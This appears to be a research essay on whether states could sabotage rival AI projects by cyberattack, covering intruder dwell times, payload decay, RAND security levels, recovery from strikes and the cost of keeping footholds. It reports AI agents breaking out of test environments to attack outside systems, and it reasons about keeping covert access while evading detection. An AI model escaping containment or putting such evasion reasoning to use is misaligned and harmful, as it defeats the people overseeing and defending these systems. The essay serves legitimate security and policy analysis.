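Littleton had a small staff and an unpatched firewall, but some of BRICKSTORM's victims were technology firms. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mandiant had been responding to these intrusions since March 2025, most notably at law firms and at companies that provide software over the internet. In the cases Mandiant investigated, the hackers had been inside for an average of 393 days.

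That figure is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise, so it isn't directly comparable with the median of 122. But at least one other investigation found a stay of similar length. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025) describes a victim whose network the hackers entered in April 2024. Security Affairs quotes the same analysis as saying they used the backdoor there until at least 3 September 2025, about 17 months later.

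Attackers are hard to evict because the affected devices have little storage and keep few traces. A security team may be unable to tell whether it has removed every copy of the malware, or even to confirm that the attacker was there. Kutscher recommends sending the devices' logs to central storage and keeping them for much longer than 90 days.

### From a median to the odds of lasting a year

A state that breaks into a rival's network today may lose access before the rival crosses the threshold. If defenders detect intruders at a constant rate, and detection is the only way to lose access, the share of intruders who still have access halves with each median dwell time. With a median of 122 days, the share left after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/122). After a year, which is about three median dwell times, about 13 per cent are left.

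Under the same formula, about one access in 32,000 would survive five years. If Volt Typhoon had started with 200 footholds, roughly the number of victims on the FBI's list, the chance of any lasting that long would have been about 0.6 per cent. Yet CISA saw signs of access that old on more than one network. BRICKSTORM is easier to reconcile with the formula, since a constant rate of loss would let about one access in nine reach 393 days.

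The five-year cases therefore contradict the idea that every intruder faces the same constant risk of being discovered. Volt Typhoon may be unusually good at hiding, but unusually weak monitoring by some of its victims probably also explains part of its success. CISA notes that some victims were small organisations with limited security, and that many organisations don't know the normal activity on their networks well enough to spot an intruder using legitimate tools.

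Such differences can have a large effect even if the overall median stays the same. In the table below, 80 per cent of the targets are strong defenders with a median dwell time of 93 days, and 20 per cent are weak ones with a median of two years. These numbers are assumptions, chosen so that the combined median is also 122 days. The table also assumes a constant detection rate within each group.

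| Time since the break-in | Same rate everywhere | Mixture | Strong defenders only | Weak defenders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 days | 50% | 50% | 40% | 89% |
| One year | 13% | 19% | 7% | 71% |
| Two years | 1.6% | 10% | 0.4% | 50% |
| Five years | 0.003% | 3.5% | under 0.001% | 18% |

In the mixture, 3.5 per cent of accesses, or seven out of 200, last five years. The median stay can therefore easily be four months even when a handful last five years. The result doesn't prove that the assumed numbers are right, because many other mixtures would also produce a few very long cases.

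Survival rates in the mixture also rise with age. In the first year 19 per cent of footholds survive, and 53 per cent of those survive the second. The rate rises even though the risk to each foothold stays the same, because defenders find most of the intruders in strong networks during the first year, leaving 73 per cent of the remaining footholds in weak ones. RAND's exploits showed a similar pattern, since those that lasted a year then died more slowly.

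A saboteur therefore can't infer from long stays in other networks that its own foothold will last. Against a strong defender, a foothold has a 7 per cent chance of lasting a year (fourth column), and one that has already lasted a year has the same chance of lasting another. If the saboteur doesn't know how good the defender is, a foothold that has lasted a year is a hopeful sign, but the defender could also have found it and be watching it.

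### Losing many footholds at once

Having several footholds helps only if defenders don't find them all at once, which is more likely when the attacker uses the same tools everywhere. In December 2025 American and Canadian agencies published technical signs of the BRICKSTORM backdoor based on eight samples, and CISA soon added three more. The Virginia Department of Health's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor CISA Alert* (2025) was one of the notices that passed these signs on, and it repeated the agencies' request that organisations search their own networks. A sample from one victim can therefore expose the attacker at other organisations that had suspected nothing.

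Suppose a state has two footholds, either of which would let it reach the rival's project, and each has a 13 per cent chance of escaping detection for a year. If defenders find them independently, the chance that at least one survives is 24 per cent. If the first discovery exposes both, the state keeps its access only if neither is found, which has a 1.6 per cent chance. With ten footholds, the chance of keeping access is 74 per cent in the first case and practically zero in the second. So if the footholds share a tool that defenders can recognise, adding more makes the whole set less likely to survive.

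In practice, word of a discovery doesn't spread that quickly or completely. American agencies and their partners publicly described Volt Typhoon's activity in May 2023, but the manager of Littleton's utility learned that the hackers were in his network only when the FBI called six months later.

Finding Volt Typhoon in one network also gives other victims less to search for, because the group adapts to each network and mostly uses the tools already there. CISA says its intrusions generally lack the usual technical signs.

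Even so, the group lost the use of a large set of hijacked routers that had hidden the traffic from many of its operations. Most of the routers were too old to receive security updates. ASIS International's *FBI* describes how American officials, with a court's permission, deleted the hackers' program from the routers and disconnected them from the rest of the set. That doesn't cancel any stolen passwords, but the hackers then need another way to use them unnoticed.

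Several footholds inside a single company are even more likely to be lost together. CISA tells organisations that find Volt Typhoon to assume it controls the whole network, and to disconnect from the internet, reset every password and check all the devices at the network's edge. An intruder with three ways in could lose all of them in one weekend and would then have to regain access.

### Where an AI company would fall

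Organisations that can monitor their own networks seem to find intruders sooner. In 2025, those that discovered an intrusion themselves took a median of nine days, while those told by outsiders took 25, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The gap was much wider in 2015, when the medians were 56 days and about 320, according to SC Media's *Companies quicker to detect breaches, hackers more aggressive*. An AI company that expects sabotage can pay for sensors, long-term logs and analysts, so its detection time should be closer to the shorter times.

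This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two groups may have faced different intruders. A victim can easily spot a clumsy criminal without help, while a careful spy may be discovered only when a government or security firm finds the same intruders elsewhere. Better monitoring probably helps, but these figures can't show how much.

Being a technology company does not make a firm a strong defender either. The high-tech sector accounted for 17 per cent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, more than any other industry, and Yoder and colleagues found the BRICKSTORM backdoor at firms that presumably had considerable technical expertise. AI companies also use network appliances and virtual machines, where BRICKSTORM hides. There seem to be no published dwell times for AI developers as a group, so the 7 per cent chance of access lasting a year at a strong defender remains an illustration.

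A saboteur would also find it hard to stay almost inactive, as Volt Typhoon does. An AI project keeps changing its machines and software, so an intruder who wants a working weapon has to re-examine the network repeatedly, and each time the defenders get another chance to notice.

A saboteur might do better to hide in the network of a weaker organisation on which the project depends. Some of Volt Typhoon's small victims provided critical services to larger organisations, and the electricity company that supplies a data centre could be as poorly protected as Littleton's was. Access there might last for years, but it would let the saboteur interrupt the data centre's power rather than corrupt a training run. The hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine kept the power off for only a few hours.

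## How AI projects change and harden as targets

A saboteur can keep its access to an AI company's network for years and still be unable to do harm there, because it wrote its payload for particular machines and software, and AI companies replace both quickly. They are also tightening their security. OpenAI and Anthropic did so within months in 2026, partly because their own models had become good enough at hacking to be dangerous. The proponents of MAIM expected hardening to be slow and costly, which seems right for bunkers and the highest levels of security but wrong for many of the changes that would stop a cyber weapon.

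### How a payload stops fitting

An AI project can make a payload useless by buying new chips, rewriting its training software or moving the work to another building.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in 2024 that it would release a new generation every year instead of every two. Older chips stay in use for a while, so a payload written for them doesn't fail everywhere at once. But a project racing towards superintelligence would probably do its most important work on its newest machines.

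Whole clusters can also appear quickly. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built its 100,000-chip Colossus cluster in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, and doubled it in another 92. Few companies build that fast, but if a first weapon against a data centre takes a year or more, a state that began studying Colossus on its opening day would have seen it double long before the weapon was ready.

An AI project may run at more than one site. Google said in December 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. A saboteur who can reach only one site may slow such a project without stopping it.

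Training software can change even faster than buildings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks on which it trains its models) for about a month in April while it overhauled the software that runs them. Anthropic did this mainly to stop models from learning to cheat, but a payload written for the old software would probably have needed rewriting.

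Suppose, for illustration, that a payload for corrupting a training run stops working if the chips, the site or the training software changes. Suppose also that these changes come at random, on average every three years for the chips, every two years for the site and every six months for the software. The combined rate is 1/3 + 1/2 + 2, or about 2.83 changes a year, so the probability that the payload still works after *t* years is exp(−2.83*t*). That is about 49 per cent after three months and 6 per cent after a year.

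A payload aimed at the cooling system would last longer. If the cooling equipment changes every five years on average, and the important work again moves every two, the payload has about an even chance of still being useful after a year, and the main risk is that the work moves elsewhere.

An intruder who still has access can update the payload, at some risk of being noticed. Rapid change can also create new vulnerabilities. Anthropic traced some of its training problems to misconfigurations and to messy code that had accumulated, and a company that makes such mistakes in its training software may also make them in its security.

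### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines the usual scale for the security of AI companies, with five levels based on which attackers each could probably stop. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

- **SL1** stops amateurs.
- **SL2** stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals.
- **SL3** stops cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and disgruntled employees.
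- **SL4** stops most standard operations by the leading state hackers.
- **SL5** stops the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed the minimum measures for each security level. Even at SL3, a company has to assume that attackers have zero-days or an insider, and it has to maintain two independent layers of security. A saboteur would then need more than one exploit, so the four-exploit chain is realistic even for a project secured only against criminals.

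RAND's security levels measure protection against the theft of model weights. RAND deliberately left out a model's integrity (whether somebody has tampered with it) and its availability (whether it runs when its owner needs it), which are what a saboteur attacks. A company at SL4 could therefore be well protected against theft and still be fairly easy to disrupt.

The newer *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers both and turns RAND's top level into specific requirements. Its *Threat Model* aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and treats a misbehaving AI model as a kind of insider. The standard's first version has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan those years ahead. The goal is to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

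### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic began a company-wide hardening effort in early April 2026. Its security team had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the targets required to return to their usual work.

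The changes would have hindered an intruder. Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights. It blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old shared systems that an intruder might have relied on.

OpenAI strengthened its security in the summer, after its own AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few weeks after the attack, OpenAI found that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's internal safety rules, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*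 (2026), published on 7 August, announced tighter network restrictions and better protection for weights. The company also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August with more detail. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and isolated risky work from the internet. AI monitors now checked what its models were doing, using roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models themselves. The security changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many jobs were still waiting to move to the new systems.

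On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back until the new requirements were in place. Four days later it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level.

Many of these controls are meant to contain AI models. But a barrier that stops a model from moving through the company's network also obstructs a human intruder, and monitors that look for strange behaviour by a model may detect a saboteur.

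Outsiders can't easily check how well any of this works, and neither company's announcement gives the RAND level it has reached. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that one of Anthropic's models broke into an outside system in April and that nobody noticed for about three months. The break-in happened in a test environment run by another organisation, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic's own network, but it does show gaps in the company's monitoring. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that important defences against the most advanced state hackers are still underfunded.

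### Chinese developers

MAIM is supposed to deter both the United States and China, but the public knows much less about Chinese projects as targets than about American ones. No Chinese developer seems to have published anything like OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their security.

Their hardware is changing too. In September 2025 Huawei announced plans to release a new generation of AI chips about once a year through 2028. The switch from Nvidia to Chinese chips hasn't been smooth. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the developer DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. It's unclear how much frontier training in China now runs on domestic chips.

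If a Chinese AI project switched from Nvidia's chips to domestic ones such as Huawei's, payloads written for Nvidia's would stop working, and an American saboteur would find Huawei's harder to buy and practise on. But the switch would also reduce a danger for the saboteur, because a weapon that works only on Huawei's chips can't easily spread to American data centres or be reused in a counterattack.

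Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, also publish the weights of many of their models. RAND notes that there is no benefit in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download. These companies may therefore have less reason to invest in security against theft, although they still have unreleased models and research to protect. The biggest unknown is whether the Chinese government itself protects the most important projects, which a foreign planner would have to find out by spying.

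### Defences against theft and defences against sabotage

A company can make it much harder to steal a frontier model's weights by limiting how much data can leave, because the weights take up terabytes. Such a limit does little to stop a sabotage payload that is already inside and needs no further instructions, since sabotage doesn't require taking anything out.

Some defences work only against sabotage. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on protecting models from tampering, recommends auditing training data for poisoned content as well as securing the infrastructure. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* explains that NIST, the American standards agency, wants data centres to save their progress and work around faulty hardware without weakening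 security. That wouldn't stop an attack, but it would reduce the resulting delay.

Protecting an AI project's weights from theft can make the project easier to sabotage. RAND advises companies to keep weights on a small number of closely guarded systems, and the SL5 standard's *Security Architecture* restricts each of its most protected zones for weights to a single facility. Using fewer locations gives thieves fewer chances, but it also makes it easier to stop the project by cutting off power to one building.

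| Defence | Effect on theft | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people and programs with standing access | Strong protection | Strong protection |
| Constant monitoring of the network | Strong protection | Strong protection |
| Limits on outgoing data | Strong protection | Some, if the payload needs outside instructions |
| Encrypting stored weights | Strong protection | Little |
| Keeping weights at one site | Makes theft harder | Makes disruption easier |
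| Auditing training data | Little | Can catch poisoned data |
| Saved copies at several sites | Makes theft easier | Reduces the delay |

These judgements are rough and depend on the details of each system. But any company that is serious about preventing theft will adopt the two defences at the top of the table, which are also the ones that most threaten a saboteur's foothold.

### The narrow band that MAIM needs

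Barnett and Scher require security that stops non-state thieves but not rival states, a range that can be roughly placed on RAND's scale. The security that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is almost exactly SL3, since it would withstand well-resourced terrorist groups and employees who leak for ideological reasons, but not the most capable states.

SL5 security would, by definition, probably stop even a great power's highest-priority operations, including sabotage of an intelligence recursion. SL4 would stop a rival's routine hacking, but this sabotage might still succeed because it would be about as high a priority as an operation can have.

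The bottom of this band is rising. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. Criminals who can use a model that finds zero-days may become as dangerous as some state hackers were a few years ago. A company that wants to keep them out will need better security than SL3 called for in 2024, which will also keep out more states. The band could become very narrow or disappear.

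States could try to keep their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage by choosing their defences selectively. A project could secure its weights while leaving its power and cooling exposed to rivals. Barnett and Scher list a similar research question, how to expose AI development to sabotage "by the right actors". But it is hard to see how a project could leave its cooling open to Chinese or American intelligence without also leaving it open to a criminal gang that wants a ransom.

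Barnett and Scher also ask whether repeated sabotage is viable, since each side might respond to every attack by fixing the flaws used in it, until no methods are left. Nobody knows the answer, but AI companies keep creating new flaws as they build, so attackers may not run out of methods for a long time.

### The request not to harden

MAIM's proponents saw the problem and proposed that states agree not to fortify their AI projects. They compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues think that even rumours of fortified data centres could frighten rivals, and that formal understandings would help stabilise the standoff.

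Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that hardening would do a state more harm than good. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Making a company's information safe from a superpower could take years and might drive away foreign researchers. They say that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

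The figures for burying data centres, however, are for protection against missiles. A cyber weapon can fail because a company has cancelled some old accounts or blocked a type of network traffic, which costs much less than building a bunker. Anthropic completed most of its first round of hardening in a few months. OpenAI's two-week pause and its monitoring were expensive, but neither company dropped out of the AI race.

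The claim holds up better for the highest levels of security. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) concludes that protecting research ideas from the strongest states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work. Some of those measures might take years to prepare. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its staff, and it planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon.

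The obstacles may be smaller for running models that a company has already trained. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that companies could build SL5 facilities for this purpose today with proven technology. An intelligence recursion would need to run huge numbers of AI researchers, so these facilities could protect a good part of it. The project would still need somewhere to train new models.

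The bigger difficulty with the request is that companies have reasons to harden that are unrelated to MAIM. They want to stop criminals and competitors from stealing models that are very expensive to train, and they now have to contain models that can hack. Many would presumably harden even if no government had ever threatened sabotage.

Hardening is a poor signal of a state's intentions, though Hendrycks and Khoja would read it as one. A company worried about its own AI agents would make many of the same changes as one preparing for a bid for dominance, and the two would look much alike from outside. Changes such as cancelled accounts are also invisible to satellites, which could count the radars and missile launchers that the 1972 treaty limited.

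MAIM allows companies to secure their AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends layered defences, strict limits on who can reach the weights, and programmes to catch disloyal employees. Hendrycks and Khoja ask only that states avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. But even the recommended measures make a cyber weapon less reliable, so two states could fully honour that request and still have fewer cyber options, leaving them more dependent on physical attack.

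Some people working on AI security want to go much further. Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5 that would protect American AI from sabotage as well as theft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists decision-makers at AI laboratories among the task force's more than 50 participants. If these efforts succeed, the United States will have protected its AI from sabotage, which is roughly what MAIM asks states not to do.

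### Does security tighten just before the threshold?

Company safety rules make this likely because they tie security to what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers AI self-improvement as well as hacking, so a project approaching an intelligence recursion should trigger stricter controls. But the framework was vague about the most dangerous models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, points out that the framework did not yet specify how the company would respond at the Critical level. OpenAI worked out much of its response in August 2026, as it approached that level, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework at the same time.

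The events of 2026 fit this pattern. Both companies tightened their security when a new model proved unusually good at hacking, and OpenAI imposed new restrictions on Astra the day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. A saboteur who had tested a weapon against either company in March would have had good reason to test it again in September.

Security could tighten more abruptly in future. The SL5 Task Force (2026), the group behind the new standard, wants laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. A company could then keep looser security while it competed for customers and switch to SL5 when it expected its AI systems to take over its research. A rival's weapon would look reliable for years, then become much less reliable in the last six months before that threshold.

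But companies may not tighten their security in time. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Its deadline for a major hardening of its internal systems is 1 July 2027. The company expects to have met most of its safety goals by the time such automation arrives, but the hardening is not among the examples it gives. The target date for the SL5 standard is 2028 or 2029.

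If a recursion began in early 2027, a saboteur would probably face a project that was much harder to attack than the poorly secured laboratories of 2025 but still short of SL5. The later the recursion begins, the worse the saboteur's position is likely to be.

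## How much delay a successful strike would buy

A weapon that gets past a project's defences must still delay the project long enough to matter. AI developers are used to equipment failing during training runs and usually lose only minutes each time, so a strike that merely interrupts a run would achieve little. A strike that destroys hardware, or leaves the developers unsure whether they can trust their model, might delay them by months, but even that could be less than their lead over the saboteur.

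### The parts of a delay

A few days of delay may be enough if the saboteur has a heavier attack almost ready. Negotiations would probably need weeks or months, and catching up with the rival requires a delay as long as the rival's lead.

The delay itself can have four parts:

- **Downtime** is the time until the machines run again.
- **Lost work** is whatever the project has to repeat because nobody had saved the results.
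- **Replacement** is the time it takes to get and install new equipment if the attack damaged the old.
- **Restoring trust** is the time staff spend making sure that the intruder has gone and that their data, software and model are sound.

These parts can overlap, since staff can check their software while they wait for new chips. The total delay is therefore often less than the sum of the parts.

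### How training runs absorb failures

Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. The chips usually work in step, so one broken chip can stop all of them. Developers therefore regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else they need to resume training. After a failure, they swap out the faulty machine, load the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved.

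Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) shows that recovering from interruptions was already routine. In 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, the job stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, and known or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 per cent of the other 419. The job still spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training and needed significant manual intervention only three times.

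Bigger jobs fail more often. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips that spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. They expect a job on 100,000 chips to fail every 18 minutes. Restarting everything would take up to ten minutes, leaving only 44 per cent of the time for training. They cut the stoppage to three minutes by dividing the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so the other groups can keep training while one recovers. They calculate that this raises the useful share to 80 per cent, though they could run only one test at nearly full scale.

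Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centres, and hardware failures interrupted the work several times an hour. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), each interruption delayed training by only tens of seconds, because the system automatically continued with fewer chips. The machines spent 93.4 per cent of the time computing. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports 97 per cent for the older Gemini 1.0, which Google trained on a smaller scale.

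Meta's system writes a checkpoint to long-term storage every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds. If a strike stopped every machine at once, the project would lose at most about 33 minutes of training, plus the time to restart.

These figures come from accidents, however, which are easier to absorb than a deliberate attack. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report 97 per cent useful time over three months on 9,600 chips. They keep enough spare machines to cover 99 per cent of cases, assuming that machines fail independently. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on failure recovery, notes that even accidental failures can come in bursts. A saboteur would try to disable many machines at once, and the spares would soon run out.

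ByteDance also keeps checkpoints in the memory and on the disks of the training machines, because loading them from there is faster. If an attack wiped all those machines, the project would have to go back to an older copy stored elsewhere. If no copy survived, it would have to start again, which could waste up to three months of work on a three-month run. A good backup can therefore reduce the lost work from months to half an hour.

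### The attack on Saudi Aramco

On 15 August 2012, malware called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 workstations at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. That was roughly three-quarters of the company's total, according to The Register's *Hack on Saudi Aramco hit 30,000 workstations, oil firm admits* (2012). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas* puts the number nearer 35,000 and says US intelligence sources blamed Iran. Aramco kept producing oil because its production systems ran on separate networks that the malware did not reach.

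An AI company might suffer more from the same attack, since its researchers work on computers. But if its training cluster were on a separate network, a run already under way could continue while the staff waited for new laptops.

Accounts of the recovery differ widely:

- Aramco said it had "cleaned and restored" the workstations and had its main internal network services back after ten days. Some of that time fell during the Eid holidays, when staff were away anyway.
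- SecurityWeek put the recovery at two weeks.
- Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, said the virus had made the computers useless and that Aramco had to replace them, according to the U.S. Army's *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense*.
- Chris Kubecka, a former security adviser to Aramco, said the company sent people to factories in Southeast Asia to buy 50,000 hard drives, and paid extra to jump the queue. In CNN's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015), the system came back online only after five months.

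Aramco had a reason to play down the damage, and Panetta, who was arguing for stronger cyber defences, had a reason to exaggerate it. But the accounts may also describe different stages of the recovery, since Aramco was referring to its main services and Kubecka to a newly secured network. Most likely, the company was working again within two weeks and then spent months replacing equipment and rebuilding a network it could trust. If so, the later stages took about ten times as long as the first.

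Aramco could recover by buying replacements because it needed ordinary hard drives. An AI project that lost its chips would find them harder to replace, especially if powerful states blocked the supply. Even xAI's first Colossus cluster took four months to build. Barnett and Scher say more research is needed on how long a country would take to make its own AI chips or build an AI data centre.

A cyberattack may not destroy any chips. Shamoon erased data, which is much easier than breaking machines. Stuxnet broke machines, but experts disagree about how much that delayed Iran's nuclear program.

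### Two strikes against a lead of a few months

Suppose a saboteur can stop the leading project completely, either for two weeks with an outage or for three months while lost hardware is replaced. These assumed figures cover the entire delay. If the saboteur's own project continues at the speed the leader had before the attack, the lead shrinks by the length of the delay.

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States. The table uses that lead and two shorter ones.

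| Lead before the strike | After a two-week outage | After a three-month loss of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | One and a half months | The saboteur is one month ahead |
| Four months | Three and a half months | One month |
| Six months | Five and a half months | Three months |

The two-week outage never changes who is ahead, and the three-month loss does so only when the lead was already short. These assumptions also favour the saboteur. If the leader loses only half its chips and continues at half speed, the three-month loss delays it by six weeks. If the leader retaliates and delays the saboteur by just as long, the lead returns to what it was.

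A recursion would make the remaining lead more valuable. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that once AI speeds up research, a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability. Suppose that a recursion makes progress ten times as fast as ordinary research, and that the saboteur starts its own when it reaches the same point. If a strike delays the leader by three months and cuts its head start from four months to one, the leader still makes ten months' worth of ordinary progress before the saboteur's recursion starts, compared with the four months' worth it was ahead before its own recursion.

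To prevent that, the saboteur would have to delay the recursion by nearly the full lead, or use the time gained to reach an agreement or prepare a heavier attack.

### What a strike cannot undo

A strike helps the saboteur most while the rival still needs its computers to reach its goal. Stopping the computers during training stops progress on the model. The same is broadly true of automated research.

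But a recursion may be harder to stop than a training run. Thousands of AI researchers don't have to work in sync, so those at one site could continue after an attack on another. The project would also keep any discoveries it had already made, so it would resume with better methods than it had when the recursion began.

Once a model is finished and its owner has copied the weights to another site, destroying the original data centre does not destroy the model. The attack may still limit how many copies the owner can run, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that the owner can rebuild the data centre or move training elsewhere. Sabotage would therefore come too late if the threshold for it were a finished superintelligence. The earlier threshold avoids this problem only if the saboteur notices that the project has crossed it and acts before the project has a model worth copying.

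The commenter on their article suggests that stealing a model's weights is also a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Backups don't protect against this. However, theft doesn't stop the rival's project. It also creates another copy of a model that the thief may consider dangerous, so it does little to address the fear that somebody will lose control of it.

### Striking again

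If one strike doesn't buy enough time, a saboteur could try another. Reuters' *Shamoon virus returns in new Saudi attacks after four-year hiatus* (2016) describes a new version of Shamoon that attackers used in Saudi Arabia in November 2016. In January 2017, another wave of attacks affected at least 22 institutions, including Sadara, a chemical company jointly owned by Aramco and Dow Chemical. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says Sadara shut down its computer network but kept operating, and announced two days later that it had contained the impact.

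Aramco took at least ten days to recover, while Sadara contained its attack in about a fifth of that time. Ukraine's grid operators needed up to six hours to restore power after the first blackout and 75 minutes, also about a fifth as long, after the second. The similar ratios are surely a coincidence, and the Saudi comparison is rough because Sadara was a different company and containing an attack is easier than fully recovering from it. But it makes sense that people recover faster once they have seen an attack and prepared for the next one.

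If a first strike delays an AI project by two weeks and each later one causes a fifth as much delay as the one before, all the later strikes together add less than four days, however many there are. This may underestimate the delay, because the saboteur could switch to a different kind of attack. If every strike instead delays the project by the full two weeks, and the saboteur needs four months to prepare each one, the project loses about 12 per cent of its time. To halve the project's speed, the saboteur would have to strike every four weeks.

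A state could also prepare several weapons in advance and use them one after another, unless the first attack led the project to find the intruder's other routes into its systems. Repeated strikes would work best against a project that repaired the damage but left those routes open.

### Suspicion of hidden damage

An AI project that discovers an intruder may repair the known damage quickly but hesitate to use its systems because staff don't know what else the intruder changed. That hesitation could delay the project longer than anything the intruder did.

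Developers already deal with an accidental version of such sabotage, called silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces wrong numbers without crashing. Wan and colleagues explain that a single wrong result can spread to the whole model because all the machines share their updates. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven machines. Finding the causes took several hours to several days.

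Google has made such checks much faster. While training Gemini 2.5, its system immediately repeated any step that looked suspicious and compared the results, which identified faulty chips within minutes instead of many hours. Only 6 per cent of the repeats found real corruption, but the false alarms added very little work because the system repeated only about 0.25 per cent of all steps.

Sabotage would be harder to rule out, because these tools are designed to detect hardware faults, and a deliberate change might not resemble one. If the staff can't tell what an intruder touched, the safest course is to return to a checkpoint from before the break-in. The median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for 122 days, so going back that far could erase four months of training, even if the intruder had changed nothing. If the run began after the break-in, the staff might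 have no checkpoint they could fully trust.

Few companies would throw away that much work on suspicion alone. Most would more likely pause, study their logs, test the model and then carry on. OpenAI's pause to tighten its security lasted two weeks. A project that suspected deliberate tampering might stop for longer, but no public case shows how long.

A saboteur can't plan on this delay, because its length depends on how cautious the rival is. A careful developer might stop for months, while one racing for dominance might run a few tests and accept the risk. MAIM mainly concerns the second kind. If that developer carries on with a model that really was sabotaged, the saboteur may have gained very little time and made the model harder to control.

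## What it costs to stay ready

A state can delay a rival's AI project with a cyber strike only if its weapon works when the project crosses the threshold. A cyber weapon that nobody maintains soon stops working, so the state has to keep checking its footholds, replacing exploits and studying the target. To keep three ways into the project open at all times, it would have to break in again roughly six times a year. The United States and China can surely afford this. The harder problems are finding enough skilled people and breaking in that often without alerting the rival.

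### A year of upkeep

The figure of six comes from the 122-day median that Mandiant found for espionage intrusions. If defenders find intruders at a constant rate, the mean life of an access is the median divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or 176 days. The mean is longer than the median because a few accesses last very long. If the state replaces each lost access immediately, it will lose about 2.1 a year for each one it maintains, or about 6.2 a year if it maintains three.

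Every re-entry gives the defenders another chance to notice. The table uses an assumed 5 per cent chance that each one alerts the rival to the whole operation. It also uses the assumed medians for strong and weak defenders from the earlier mixture of targets.

| Median time before detection | Mean life of an access | Re-entries a year to keep three | Chance that a re-entry alerts the rival within a year |
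|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days (strong defender) | 134 days | 8.2 | 34% |
| 122 days | 176 days | 6.2 | 27% |
| Two years (weak defender) | 2.9 years | 1.0 | 5% |

These odds are too favorable to the saboteur because they are calculated as if every attempt to regain access succeeds and the rival learns nothing when an access fails. But in this calculation an access fails only because defenders find it, so the rival would be catching an intruder about six times a year. A company that found one access might then find all three, so the state would probably have to spread its accesses among the project's suppliers as well.

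The state also has to check whether it still has each access, and every check carries a small risk. If an access lasts 176 days on average, a state that checks monthly will take about 15 days on average to notice a loss. If it checks only every six months to reduce the risk, the average delay rises to about three and a half months.

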